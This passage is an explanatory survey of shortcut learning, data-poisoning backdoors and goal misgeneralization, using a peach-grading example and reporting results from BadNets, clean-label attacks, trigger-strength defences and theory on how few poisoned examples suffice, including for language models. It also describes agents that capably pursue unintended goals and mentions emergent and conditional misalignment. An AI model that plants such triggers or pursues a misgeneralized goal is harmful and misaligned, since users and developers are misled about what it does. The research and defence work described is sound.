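# Backdoors, Natural Shortcuts and Goal Misgeneralization

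## What shortcuts, backdoors and goal misgeneralization are

Machine learning models learn whatever regularities help them get the training examples right, including some unrelated to the task. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on an incidental correlation, so it works on data like the training data but fails when the correlation breaks. A *backdoor* is behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, the *trigger*. Usually, an attacker planted the backdoor by tampering with the training data. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent (a system that acts rather than labels inputs) is trained on a correct reward but competently pursues a different goal in new situations.

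Work on shortcuts comes mostly from people worried about reliability, work on backdoors from computer security, and work on goal misgeneralization from AI safety, so their vocabularies differ. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers rarely discuss the parallels between shortcuts and security.

Suppose the owner of a packing shed wants a camera to sort peaches. She collects several thousand photographs of single peaches, and an experienced grader labels each one "ripe" or "unripe". A neural network then learns to predict the label from the picture. As a peach ripens, the background colour of its skin turns from green to yellow. But the shed keeps ripe fruit in blue crates and unripe fruit in white ones, and nobody changed this for the photographs, so a strip of blue plastic runs along the edge of every picture of a ripe peach.

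### Features and the training distribution

The *training distribution* is the source of the training examples, treated as a probability distribution over inputs and labels. In the shed example, it includes the orchard, the camera, the summer light, the habit with the crates and everything else that shaped the photographs. Developers usually hold back a random part of their data for testing. These photographs come from the same distribution (statisticians call them independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.), so they have the blue strips too. Photographs from another shed, where all the crates are grey, would be *out of distribution*.

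A *feature* is a property of the input. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) defines it as a yes/no function φ: X → {0,1}, where X is the set of possible inputs. For example, φ_blue(x) equals 1 if picture x has a blue strip and 0 if it does not. The *support* of a feature is the set of training examples where the function equals 1. The support of φ_blue is all the ripe peaches. The definition does not depend on who put the property there or whether a person would notice it.

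Yellow skin and blue plastic both predict the label in the shed's data. Yellow skin is a *core feature*, meaning that it defines the intended task and keeps predicting the label when conditions change. Blue plastic is a *spurious feature*, which predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the task. Papers define these terms slightly differently. *DDB* (2025), a paper on correcting unbalanced image datasets, defines core features as those that causally determine the correct label, and spurious features as those that correlate with it because of peculiarities of the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* requires someone to first specify which input features are relevant to the task. Any correlation between the label and the remaining features then counts as spurious, even if it is perfect.

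The same survey separates spurious correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Ripe peaches tend to be bigger than unripe ones in any orchard, so size would predict the label however carefully the owner drew her sample. The blue strip predicts the label only because of how she collected the pictures, and a week with the crates swapped would remove that correlation.

Whether a correlation counts as spurious depends partly on what the developer wanted, which is not in the training data. In statistics, "spurious" means non-causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed how machine-learning researchers use the word and found very few who relied on a causal definition. Most judged a correlation by whether it is relevant to the task, whether it holds up on unseen data, whether a human would use it, or whether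 using it does harm. These tests can give different answers. For example, peach size may predict ripeness fairly well in other orchards, and a human grader may well consider it, but the task is to judge ripeness, not size.

### Why many rules fit the same data

The learning algorithm receives only pictures and labels. The rule "yellow skin means ripe" gets every photograph right, but so do "blue strip means ripe", "yellow skin and blue strip means ripe", "yellow skin or blue strip means ripe" and many stranger rules. Bell and Wang point out that infinitely many functions fit any fixed training set perfectly. The developer has only limited control over which of them training finds.

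D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem *underspecification*. They measure a predictor f by its predictive risk

R_P(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average loss ℓ, or penalty for error, on examples (X, Y) from the training distribution P. A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors with similarly low risk. Thousands more photographs from the same shed would weed out some rules, chiefly those that memorize individual pictures, but every new photograph would repeat the coincidence of skin and crate. What selects one of the surviving rules is the *inductive bias* of the method (all the assumptions built into it, such as the network's architecture) together with chance, for instance the random numbers from which training starts.

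To tell two such rules apart, the owner needs a *distinguishing example*, a training case on which the intended rule and its rival give different outputs. A ripe peach in a white crate would be one, but her collection has no such examples.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with *structural* failure, where the best achievable score on the training distribution requires the spurious feature. Suppose some peaches have an in-between colour, and the grader squeezes these to decide, chalking a tick on the crate beside each soft one. Photographs don't show softness, so the tick is the only visible trace of his judgement. A network that ignored it would make more mistakes on the shed's own test photographs than a network that used it. In the blue strip example, by contrast, a perfectly good rule was available, and the network may have failed to learn it.

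To help tell the two failures apart, the owner can train the network ten times from different random starting points. A structural problem should produce the same defect each time, whereas underspecification can produce different ones. This test is only rough, because a strong enough inductive bias towards crates would make all ten networks agree even if the cause were underspecification.

### Shortcuts

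The term "shortcut" in this sense comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which defines it as a decision rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails out of distribution. The paper sorts decision rules into nested sets. The largest set contains all possible rules, most of them useless ("ripe if the picture contains a shadow"). Some of these rules fit the training photographs, but a portion of those overfit, relying on accidents of particular pictures and failing on held-out ones. A smaller set also passes the i.i.d. test. It includes both the blue-strip rule and the skin-colour rule, which would score equally well on held-out photographs. The innermost set contains the rules that still work as intended out of distribution.

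A spurious correlation is thus a property of a dataset, and a trained model has a shortcut only if it relies on that correlation. Geirhos and colleagues call such correlations "shortcut opportunities". An auditor who notices the blue strips has found one, but to learn whether the network relies on them, she still has to photograph ripe peaches in white crates and check the output.

### Backdoors

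Suppose a grower wants to sell unripe peaches to the shed at the ripe price. He gains access to the training photographs before the network is trained, chooses a few dozen of green peaches, edits a small star-shaped sticker onto each peach and changes the labels to "ripe". If the attack works, the network will classify any peach with a star on it as ripe and will sort all other peaches as well as it would have without the altered photographs.

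Those are the two requirements of a backdoor, and Khaddaj and colleagues state them formally. Let S be the clean training set. The attacker may alter at most a fraction α of it, so he splits S into a part S_P to poison and an untouched remainder S_C. A function τ adds the trigger to an example and rewrites its label, which turns S_P into the poisoned set P = τ(S_P). Write Perf(A → B) for the average performance on set B of a model trained on set A. For a set S′ of inputs that the attacker cares about, he needs:

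- *effectiveness*: Perf(S_C ∪ P → τ(S′)) is large;
- *imperceptibility*: Perf(S_C ∪ P → S′) ≈ Perf(S → S′).

τ rewrites the label as well as the picture, so good performance on τ(S′) means giving the attacker's answer. Imperceptibility refers to the model's scores on ordinary inputs, so the sticker itself may be easy to see.

A common measure of effectiveness is the *attack success rate*. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, write it as Pr[f(T(x)) = y_target | y ≠ y_target], where T adds only the trigger and y is the true label. If the target label is "ripe", the condition y ≠ y_target means that only unripe peaches count, because even a network that had learned nothing about stars would label a ripe peach with a star "ripe".

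The grower's attack is a *dirty-label* attack because he used wrong labels. In a *clean-label* attack, as *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines it, the poisoned examples keep their original labels. The grower would put stars only on ripe peaches and leave the label "ripe" unchanged. When a green peach is labelled "ripe", only the star connects it to that label. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) makes this point about mislabelled poison in general. When a yellow peach has a star, its skin already shows that it is ripe, and Turner and colleagues reason that the network then has little reason to associate the star with anything.

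By the definitions above, a trigger is also a spurious feature. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* represents it as an adversarial feature f_adv that the attacker adds to the inputs, along with a correlation c(f_adv, f_target) between it and the label. The attacker creates this correlation in the dataset, and it doesn't exist in the world. Khaddaj and colleagues likewise represent the trigger by a function φ_p that equals 1 on inputs with the pattern and 0 on the rest. φ_star and φ_blue are therefore the same kind of formal object, but they differ in how they came to be in the data. This doesn't settle whether training treats them alike.

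A *natural backdoor* is a trigger that works on a model whose training data nobody tampered with. For example, if the grower hears about the crates, he can exploit one by sending his green peaches in blue crates. *Securing Code Understanding* (2026), which studies models that process program code, treats natural backdoors as a form of shortcut learning from clean but biased data.

Shortcuts and backdoors are similar but not identical. A network that relies on the blue strip alone also rejects ripe peaches in white crates, so it makes mistakes when the cue is missing. The network with the planted star computes something like "yellow skin or star" and handles starless fruit correctly. A cue is a shortcut in the full sense when it replaces the core feature, but it looks much more like a backdoor when it is added to a working rule, regardless of how it got there.

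### Goal misgeneralization

A wheeled robot now replaces the camera. It takes peaches out of the crates and fills a box for market. It learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which it tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and training strengthens the actions that led to more reward. The owner correctly sets the reward at one point for each ripe peach in the box and nothing for an unripe one. Throughout training, the ripe peaches are in the blue crates. After training, a new crew fills the crates at random. The robot steers around a stack of pallets, finds the blue crates, lifts out hard green peaches without bruising any, and fills the box.

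*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) calls the reward function that the designer trained the agent on, R, the *intended objective*, and the function that the agent appears to optimize, R′, its *behavioural objective*. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent still acts capably in a new environment but earns low reward, appearing to optimize some R′ different from R. The paper's best-known case comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the coin was always at the far right during training.

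The proposed test for whether an agent "acts capably" compares two explanations of the path it follows in the new environment. The first is a weighted mixture of agents, each pursuing some reward function, and the second is a weighted mixture of "devices", which are fixed policies that pursue nothing. If the path is on average more probable under the agents than under the devices, and reward is low, the case counts as goal misgeneralization.

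*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if one can view it as performing the corresponding task well. The model need not represent the goal internally or "desire" anything. But it must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that it could do the task after a little further tuning. A robot that could not learn to tell ripe fruit from green even with some extra training would fall outside this definition.

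This condition separates goal misgeneralization from *capability failure*, in which the agent simply becomes incompetent. If new lamps in the shed had made the robot drop peaches and drive into walls, that would have been a capability failure. The distinction matters for safety because, as Langosco and colleagues argue, incompetence leads only to accidents, while an agent that capably pursues a wrong objective can use its skill to reach arbitrarily bad states. It also matters for remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that giving a planning agent a better model of its surroundings can make matters worse if its estimate of reward is biased, because it then plans more competently towards the wrong goal.

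In practice, the distinction is hard to draw. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) accepts it in principle but argues that nobody can yet show conclusively that the reported examples involve a learned goal. The robot may be pursuing blue crates, or it may never have learned to recognize ripeness, and its behavior would look the same either way.

A wrong reward is a separate fault. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses *goal misspecification* for cases where the goal a developer or user gives the system is an imperfect proxy for the one they had in mind. If the owner had given a point for every peach in the box, ripe or not, a box of green peaches would have earned full points. The two faults differ in how the training reward would have scored the bad behaviour. Misspecification would have given it a high score, whereas the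 reward in the shed as described would have given it zero, but the robot never learned this because the situation never came up in training.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, turn that last observation into a definition. Let R be the true goal, R̃ a *proxy goal* such as "empty the blue crates", and V the expected total reward of a policy π in a training situation θ. The situation is *non-distinguishing* if

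argmax_π V^R̃(π; θ) ⊆ argmax_π V^R(π; θ),

that is, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the true goal. Training in such a situation never penalizes optimal pursuit of the proxy. The danger is greatest when nearly all training situations are of this kind and nearly all situations in use are not.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this resembles the camera's problem, but they emphasize that the shortcut is in the reward function the agent appears to follow, rather than in the policy, as in ordinary shortcut learning. A robot with a shortcut policy might repeat the motions that used to lead to the blue crates, while a robot with a shortcut goal would find a new route to them if somebody blocked the old one.

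### Three questions about the cases

A *forced cue* is one that any general rule must use to fit the training labels, like the star on green peaches labeled "ripe". A *chosen cue* is one of several that would each be enough to fit the labels, like the blue strip alongside yellow skin.

The first question is whether networks learn planted triggers and natural shortcuts in the same way. The formal definitions group the two together, but a network has to learn a dirty-label trigger to fit the mislabelled training examples, while it could fit its training data without relying on the blue strip. Similar behaviour could therefore have two different causes.

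A further question is whether a single *simplicity bias* explains both. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to rely on simpler cues when several fit the data, though "simpler" has several definitions. The bias has an obvious role when the network could have used a different cue. But if the only alternative to using a cue is memorizing individual pictures, the labels explain much of why the network relies on it.

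The last question is whether the answer carries over to goals. The robot's two candidate goals earned the same reward throughout training, so the robot is in the same position as the network with the blue strips. Results from forced cues may therefore be only weak evidence of which goal an agent acquires. Language models make the question harder because they can acquire a general disposition instead of a goal with a visible target. *Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that follows fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) on narrow harmful data. *Conditional misalignment* is misalignment that appears only when the prompt contains cues from the training data, so those cues look much like unintended triggers.

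## A planted trigger measured as an ordinary feature

Testing whether networks learn planted triggers and natural shortcuts in the same way requires a measurement that applies to both. In 2023, Khaddaj and colleagues proposed measuring how much a model's output changes with each extra training example that has a given feature, planted or natural.

### The first planted triggers

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, imagined a customer who pays somebody else to train a network and checks the result only on her own held-out data. Their first target was a network that classified small greyscale images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset with an error rate of 0.5%. They copied some training images, lit up a single pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, labelled it with a wrong digit and retrained the network. They repeated this for all 90 pairs of true and false digits.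 The error on clean images never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points, and the network output the attacker's digit for at least 99.91% of images with the bright pixel. That corner is dark in every unaltered image, so no clean example contradicted the link between the bright pixel and the attacker's label.

They then put stickers the size of a Post-it note on pictures of stop signs. The resulting networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. For a test outside the dataset, they stuck a yellow Post-it on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

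Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of a sign network that were active only when the sticker was present. Those neurons still responded to the sticker after the team retrained the later layers on Swedish signs, and the sticker cut accuracy on Swedish signs from 74.9% to 61.6%.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

Many early defences treated poisoned examples as outliers, using methods from robust statistics, where most of the data come from one distribution and an adversary supplies the rest. The guarantees of these methods depend on knowing something about that distribution, for instance that it is roughly Gaussian. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that without one, a defender has no general way to tell a trigger from a feature that belongs in the data.

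To show this, they rendered hats with graphics software and pasted them onto varying numbers of cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The cats kept their correct label. Models trained on the altered dataset were more likely to predict "cat" when a test picture of something else contained a hat. Hats already occur in ImageNet, though rarely, and a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag it.

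Adding a small tennis ball to another picture can be enough to make a classifier output "tennis ball", even when nobody has tampered with ImageNet, its training data. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite a 2019 finding by Liu and colleagues about CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. Pasting deer antlers onto a picture from another class makes models more likely to call it a deer.

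In these examples, the hat is a spurious feature in the ordinary sense, because it has nothing to do with being a cat. But antlers are part of a deer, and a tennis ball is the object the label names, so a model that relies on them has learned core features. The attacker exploits the model's treatment of these features as sufficient, even on a frog. Antlers and tennis balls therefore show that a clean model can have a working trigger, but not that it has learned a shortcut.

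The examples do support the claim about defences. Some methods assume that poisoned images form a separate cluster in the network's internal representation, but attackers have found ways to prevent this separation. Others assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. A defence by Jin and colleagues assumes that poisoned examples do not help accuracy on clean data, which may be false for a well-made clean-label attack. Still others assume that the training data contains many examples of every feature the model needs, although many useful features are rare.

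### How strong is a feature?

Khaddaj and colleagues replace these assumptions with one about strength. Let S be the training set, Φ(S) the support of a feature φ (the examples that have it), and S′ a random subset of S on which somebody trains a model. Write f(z; S′) for that model's *margin* on example z, meaning its score for the labelled class minus its highest score for any other class. A positive margin means that the model outputs the label. The *output function* is

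g_φ(k) = E_{z∼Φ(S)} E_{S′} [ f(z; S′) | |Φ(S′)| = k, z ∉ S′ ].

In words, take the models whose training subset happened to contain exactly k examples with the feature, and average their margins on examples with the feature that they did not train on. The *strength* of the feature at k is the gain from one more example:

s_φ(k) = g_φ(k+1) − g_φ(k).

Suppose the grower put stars on 40 green peaches and labelled them "ripe". A model trained on a random half of the photographs then has about 20 starred peaches in its training set. Take the invented values g_star(19) = −0.4, g_star(20) = 0.1 and g_star(21) = 0.5. The strength is 0.5 at k = 19 and 0.4 at k = 20, and the twentieth starred example changes the average model's answer on a new starred peach from "unripe" to "ripe". Suppose also that 40 other photographs happen to show a leaf on the stem, with g_leaf(20) = 3.00 and g_leaf(21) = 3.01.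 The models classify leafy peaches well, but the leafy examples contribute little to this, and the strength at k = 20 is only 0.01.

For a support of p examples, the strengths add up to the total effect:

g_φ(p) − g_φ(0) = s_φ(0) + s_φ(1) + … + s_φ(p−1).

If a backdoor works, the left side is large, so the strength must be large for at least one k. The formal assumption goes further, requiring that at one particular k, set by the size of the random subsets, the trigger is stronger by some fixed amount than every other feature *with the same number of examples*.

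To see such a curve, the team planted a red square in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, changed their labels to one class, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. A random half contains about 250 of the 500 altered images, but the number varies by chance, and that variation reveals the slope. The margin on unseen red-square images rose steadily with k, while the margin on clean images stayed flat. (With a small network that trains in about 40 seconds, 100,000 models took roughly a day on 16 graphics processors.)

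### Finding and removing the strongest feature

A defender does not know which images are poisoned, so she cannot compute the trigger's strength directly. Khaddaj and colleagues instead estimate it with *datamodels*, which approximate a model's margin on image z by a sum of weights, one for each image in the subset the model was trained on. The weight of image i for z estimates how much training on i raises the margin on z. A feature's strength is approximately the average weight that its examples have for one another, minus the average weight that all other training images have for them. Finding the strongest feature therefore means finding a group of images with unusually high weights for one another.

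The team first checked the assumption knowing which images were poisoned. They estimated the trigger's effect on each training image and computed the AUROC, the percentage chance that a random poisoned image gets a higher value than a random clean one. Random guessing would give 50. They did this for eight attacks on CIFAR-10, again with 100,000 models for each attack.

They then tested the defence without using knowledge of which images were poisoned. Finding the best group exactly is computationally infeasible, so they ran a local search from 1,000 random starting points for each of ten group sizes and scored every image by how often it appeared in a solution. They deleted the highest-scoring 10% of images (20% for the second attack in the table, which had more poison) and trained a new model on the rest.

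| Attack | Poison ratio | AUROC | Accuracy on triggered images, before → after removal | Attack success rate, before → after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, one trigger | 1.5% | 99.9 | 19.9% → 85.1% | 87.9% → 0.8% |
| Dirty-label, same trigger | 5% | 60.9 (later 99.3) | 12.9% → 83.1% | 96.4% → 1.4% |
| Dirty-label, another trigger | 1.5% | 98.0 | 49.6% → 84.1% | 50.5% → 1.2% |
| Dirty-label, same other trigger | 5% | 97.7 | 10.7% → 83.7% | 99.2% → 2.3% |
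| Clean-label, images made harder | 1.5% | 99.9 | 75.6% → 83.7% | 15.7% → 0.9% |
| Clean-label, images made harder | 5% | 99.9 | 41.9% → 84.8% | 58.6% → 0.8% |
| Clean-label, ordinary images | 5% | 97.0 | 71.7% → 84.0% | 26.1% → 3.6% |
| Clean-label, ordinary images | 10% | 98.3 | 52.1% → 84.7% | 50.6% → 3.4% |

Accuracy on clean images was about 86% to 87% before the removal and fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points. By contrast, two of the outlier methods had almost no effect on the first dirty-label attack, and accuracy on triggered images was still near 20%.

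The evidence that the trigger is the *strongest* feature is less direct than the table may suggest. A high AUROC means that poisoned images depend on other poisoned images more than clean images do, but it doesn't rank the trigger against hats, grass or any other named feature. The search is a better test, because an equally strong natural group could have displaced the poisoned one. However, the defence of Jin and colleagues, which relies instead on the assumption about clean accuracy, did as well or slightly better on six of the eight attacks and clearly worse only when the clean-label images were ordinary ones. Success at removing triggers therefore doesn't show that strength is what defines them.

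In the second row, the attack worked 96% of the time, yet the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. A random half of the data contained enough poisoned images for the models to learn the trigger fully, so a few more or fewer made no difference to the margin. The team retrained on random subsets of 30% instead of 50%. Each subset then contained few enough poisoned images that their number affected the margin again, and the AUROC rose from 60.9 to 99.34.

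Strength is thus a local slope, and it can be zero for a feature on which a model relies completely. The blue strip in the packing shed would probably score near zero even if the network used nothing else, because thousands of ripe peaches have it, every random half of the data contains plenty of them, and one more would change nothing. The strip also falls outside the formal assumption, which compares the trigger only with features that appear in equally many examples. The method suits rare features, including most planted triggers, but works poorly on the widespread correlations that usually cause shortcuts.

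### When the image already gives the answer

In the table, a poison ratio of 5% produced success rates of 96% and 99% with false labels, 59% with true labels on images that the attacker had made harder, and 26% with true labels on ordinary images. The comparison is rough because only the runs with false labels also used image augmentation of a certain kind, but the order matches what Turner and colleagues found in 2019.

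They first applied the standard attack only to images that already belonged to the target class. Even when they stamped a quarter of a class's images, the success rate exceeded 50% for just one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. With false labels, about 75 stamped images in the whole training set had been enough. They trace the difference to the training updates, which depend mostly on examples the network currently gets wrong, so a stamped bird that the network already recognizes as a bird contributes little.

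So the team made the birds harder for a network to recognize. They changed the pixels slightly in the direction that most increased a separately trained network's error, while keeping each picture recognizable to a person. Then they added the trigger and kept the true label. With this change, 75 images were enough for a success rate above 50% on half the classes. Throughout training, the network's loss stayed high on versions of these images without the trigger, which suggests that it never learned to recognize them by their content.

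More surprisingly, a little random noise on the stamped images usually strengthened the attack, but a lot of it ruined the attack. A plausible explanation is that the model learns a strong link between trigger and label only when the trigger has to outweigh a visible bird during training. If heavy noise hides the bird, a weak link would be enough to fit the training example, but too weak to override a clearly visible frog at test time.

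*Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri, 2022) complicates this account. The researchers added patterns to correctly labelled images and found a clear effect from as few as one to three examples among 50,000 or more. However, their measure is much more sensitive than a test of whether an attack succeeds. It counts the test images on which the pattern raises the probability of the target class by more than 0.1 (with ten classes), whereas an attack must change the final answer. The clearest effects also came from noise spread over the whole image, which the networks generally picked up more readily than small patches like the one Turner and colleagues used. Together, the results suggest that networks often register a redundant cue but give it little control over the output when the image content is enough to classify the image.

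### Spare capacity and easy triggers

A network can add a trigger rule to a working classifier only if it has spare capacity. Manoj and Blum (2021) formalized this for two-class problems in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*. Suppose the learner chooses from a set of classifiers H that includes the true one, h*. The *memorization capacity* is the largest number of separate sets of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible combination while still agreeing with h* on ordinary data with probability 1. A backdoor attack exists if this capacity is at least 1 for sets of triggered inputs, and no attack can meet their criteria if it is 0.

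A linear classifier shows where the room comes from. Suppose pictures are vectors with d coordinates, but ordinary pictures occupy only an s-dimensional subspace, and the true label is the sign of ⟨w*, x⟩ for some w* in that subspace. The attacker picks a trigger η at right angles to the subspace and adds it to pictures. Consider the classifier with weights w* + cη:

- for an ordinary picture, ⟨w* + cη, x⟩ = ⟨w*, x⟩, because ⟨η, x⟩ = 0;
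- for a triggered picture, ⟨w* + cη, x + η⟩ = ⟨w*, x⟩ + c‖η‖².

The first line means that nothing changes on clean data. In the second line, a large enough c with the right sign always produces the attacker's label. The capacity here is at least d − s, one for each unused direction, such as the dark corner of the MNIST images. Capacity is zero if, for example, ordinary data fill a convex region around the origin and the learner may use only linear boundaries through the origin, because any shift of the boundary would cause errors on ordinary data.

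In this theory, the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned examples, however much clean data the learner adds. This fits a large later study by Souly and colleagues (2025), cited in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026), in which poisoning language models of very different sizes took a nearly constant number of documents. But the theorem covers dirty-label attacks on a learner that fits its training data perfectly. It explains why a network can learn a trigger when fitting the labels requires it, but not which cue the network would learn if several cues fit the labels.

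How easily a model learns a trigger depends on the clean data as well as the trigger. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, proved error bounds for triggers that shift every poisoned input by the same vector. A shift of a given length works best in the direction where clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction can work, which helps explain why triggers that people cannot see can succeed. With Gaussian data that vary in every direction, the shift's squared length has to grow roughly with the logarithm of the sample size for the trigger to work.

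Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, confirmed the result about direction in a setting with about as many dimensions as data points, but they revised another of the 2023 conclusions, that larger triggers always work better. They fixed the trigger's size at test time, as with a sticker of limited size, and varied it only in training. For squared loss and a training trigger of strength t, the weight that the model puts on the trigger direction is approximately

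h(t) = At / (B + Ct²),

with positive constants A, B and C. This rises to a peak at t = √(B/C) and then declines. A huge training trigger makes the poisoned examples so easy that a small weight fits them, and a small weight does little for a modest sticker later. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, showed the same peak on two CIFAR-10 classes. As in the work of Turner and colleagues, examples that are too easy teach the network little about the trigger.

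Seddik and Seddik studied how the required trigger strength grows as the poisoned share π shrinks. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, the strength grows as π^(−1/2), so cutting the poisoned share to a hundredth requires a trigger ten times as strong. If the features adapt to the data, as in most modern networks, the strength grows only as π^(−1/4), and the same cut requires a trigger about 3.2 times as strong. The calculation is for a single artificial neuron with an idealized feature. But in their experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and other data, networks that learned features also needed weaker triggers than networks with fixed features at every share they tried.

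Seddik and Seddik exclude triggers that overlap with the real difference between the classes. A clean classifier already responds to such a trigger, and if the overlap has the right sign, the trigger succeeds without any poisoned data. They say this "is not a backdoor". By that criterion, antlers and tennis balls would not count as backdoors.

### From indistinguishable to learned alike

Khaddaj and colleagues established that a defender who knows nothing about the data cannot tell some triggers from natural features. Networks trivially learn a trigger by the same process as a natural feature when both have the same relation to the labels. If a photographer had found cats wearing exactly those hats, the dataset and the training would have been the same. This argument does not cover triggers that relate to the labels differently. The star on green peaches is a forced cue, while the blue strip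 is a chosen one, and Turner and colleagues showed how much this difference matters.

The strength assumption is a reason not to treat planted triggers and natural features as interchangeable. The defence works because the trigger is stronger than other features that appear in equally many examples. This is a difference of degree, and some natural features may well be comparably strong. Khaddaj and colleagues did not compute the strength of hats, tennis balls or antlers, so we don't know how these compare with a trigger.

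*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor as a region of the network's internal feature space that input patterns other than the planted trigger can also reach. These patterns can still activate the backdoor after a defender has trained the network to ignore the original trigger. The function that detects the planted trigger therefore describes the dataset accurately but captures only part of the rule the network learned.

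*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attached a shallow two-layer branch to a deeper network and trained both on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. Early in training, the shallow branch responded more to the trigger than the deeper network did and was worse at classifying ordinary images. In the deeper network, poisoned images often stayed near their true classes. These results distinguish the trigger from core features, but the experiment included no natural shortcut for comparison.

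*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) found shortcut learning spread over the whole network. Shallow layers mostly encoded the spurious feature, and deep layers mostly lost the core feature. This seems to differ from the dedicated trigger neurons that Gu and colleagues found, though the two studies used different methods. The data probably explains some of the difference. A network with a dirty-label backdoor still needs the core features to classify its clean examples, so losing them would raise its training loss. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues removed that need by making every training image of a class harder to recognize and stamping the trigger on all of them. The network then failed on unstamped images across the whole class, so the trigger had replaced the core features, as a full shortcut does.

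## Watermarks, backgrounds and annotation artifacts that nobody planted

Cues also get into datasets by accident, through the way people collect, write and label the examples. Researchers often call a model's reliance on such a cue the *Clever Hans* effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recounts that Hans had learned to respond to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

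Removing such a cue from examples that normally have it tests whether a model depends on it, while adding it to other examples tests whether it works as a trigger. The best-known natural cases give quite different results on these two tests.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs of everyday things such as people, trains, cars and horses. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen et al., 2019) compared two classifiers on it. One used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarizes the local patterns in an image as a long list of numbers. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on other images. Both had excellent test scores, including on horses.

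The team then computed heatmaps with a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It splits the model's output f(x) into a contribution R_p from each input pixel p, so that

Σ_p R_p = f(x).

The largest contributions came from the horse and its rider for the deep network, but from the lower left corner of the picture for the Fisher-vector model. About a fifth of the horse photographs have a source tag there, a line of text giving where the picture came from, and other classes rarely have one. Nobody had noticed the tags because people seldom look through ten thousand photographs, and testing on pictures from the same collection could not expose the problem.

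Removing the tag from a horse picture greatly weakened the Fisher-vector model's output for "horse" but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photo of a Ferrari changed the Fisher-vector model's answer from "car" to "horse". Anyone with an image editor could therefore use the tag as a trigger, even though nobody had tampered with the training data.

Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the model must have had other ways to recognize horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped its heatmaps automatically and found four strategies. One relied on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the tag (one for upright pictures and one for wide ones). The tag thus supplemented a rule that already partly worked. This makes it more like a backdoor than the blue strip in the packing shed, which appeared with every ripe peach.

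The deep network trained on the same photographs did not use the tag, so the photographs did not force a model to rely on it. But the same grouping method showed that the deep network had a different shortcut. The network needed square inputs, so the software filled in the edges of each picture. Aeroplane pictures mostly have plain blue sky at the edges, and the resulting border pattern became a cue for "aeroplane". Changing how the software filled the edges strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this preprocessing artifact when they went through the heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand.

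### The watermark on cartons

In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) noticed that many training pictures in ImageNet's "carton" class, which covers cardboard boxes, have a watermark in Chinese characters across the middle. The text names a carton factory or a contact there, and the team suspects that the correlation between watermark and class comes from the web, where ImageNet's pictures originated. None of the carton pictures in the validation set has the watermark. ResNet-50, a standard image network, classified only 48% of these correctly, compared with 76% across all 1,000 classes.

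To test the cue directly, the team put a transparent watermark on every validation picture. The watermark repeated the Chinese word for "shortcut". The text in the training pictures is different, so any effect had to come from the presence of such a watermark rather than its exact wording. The comparison included CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match internet pictures with their accompanying text.

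| Model | Accuracy without watermark | Change in accuracy with watermark | Change in average probability of "carton" | Change in accuracy on real cartons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 points | +7.56 points | +40 points |
| ViT-B/32, same training pictures | 75.9% | −8.7 points | +1.20 points | +34 points |
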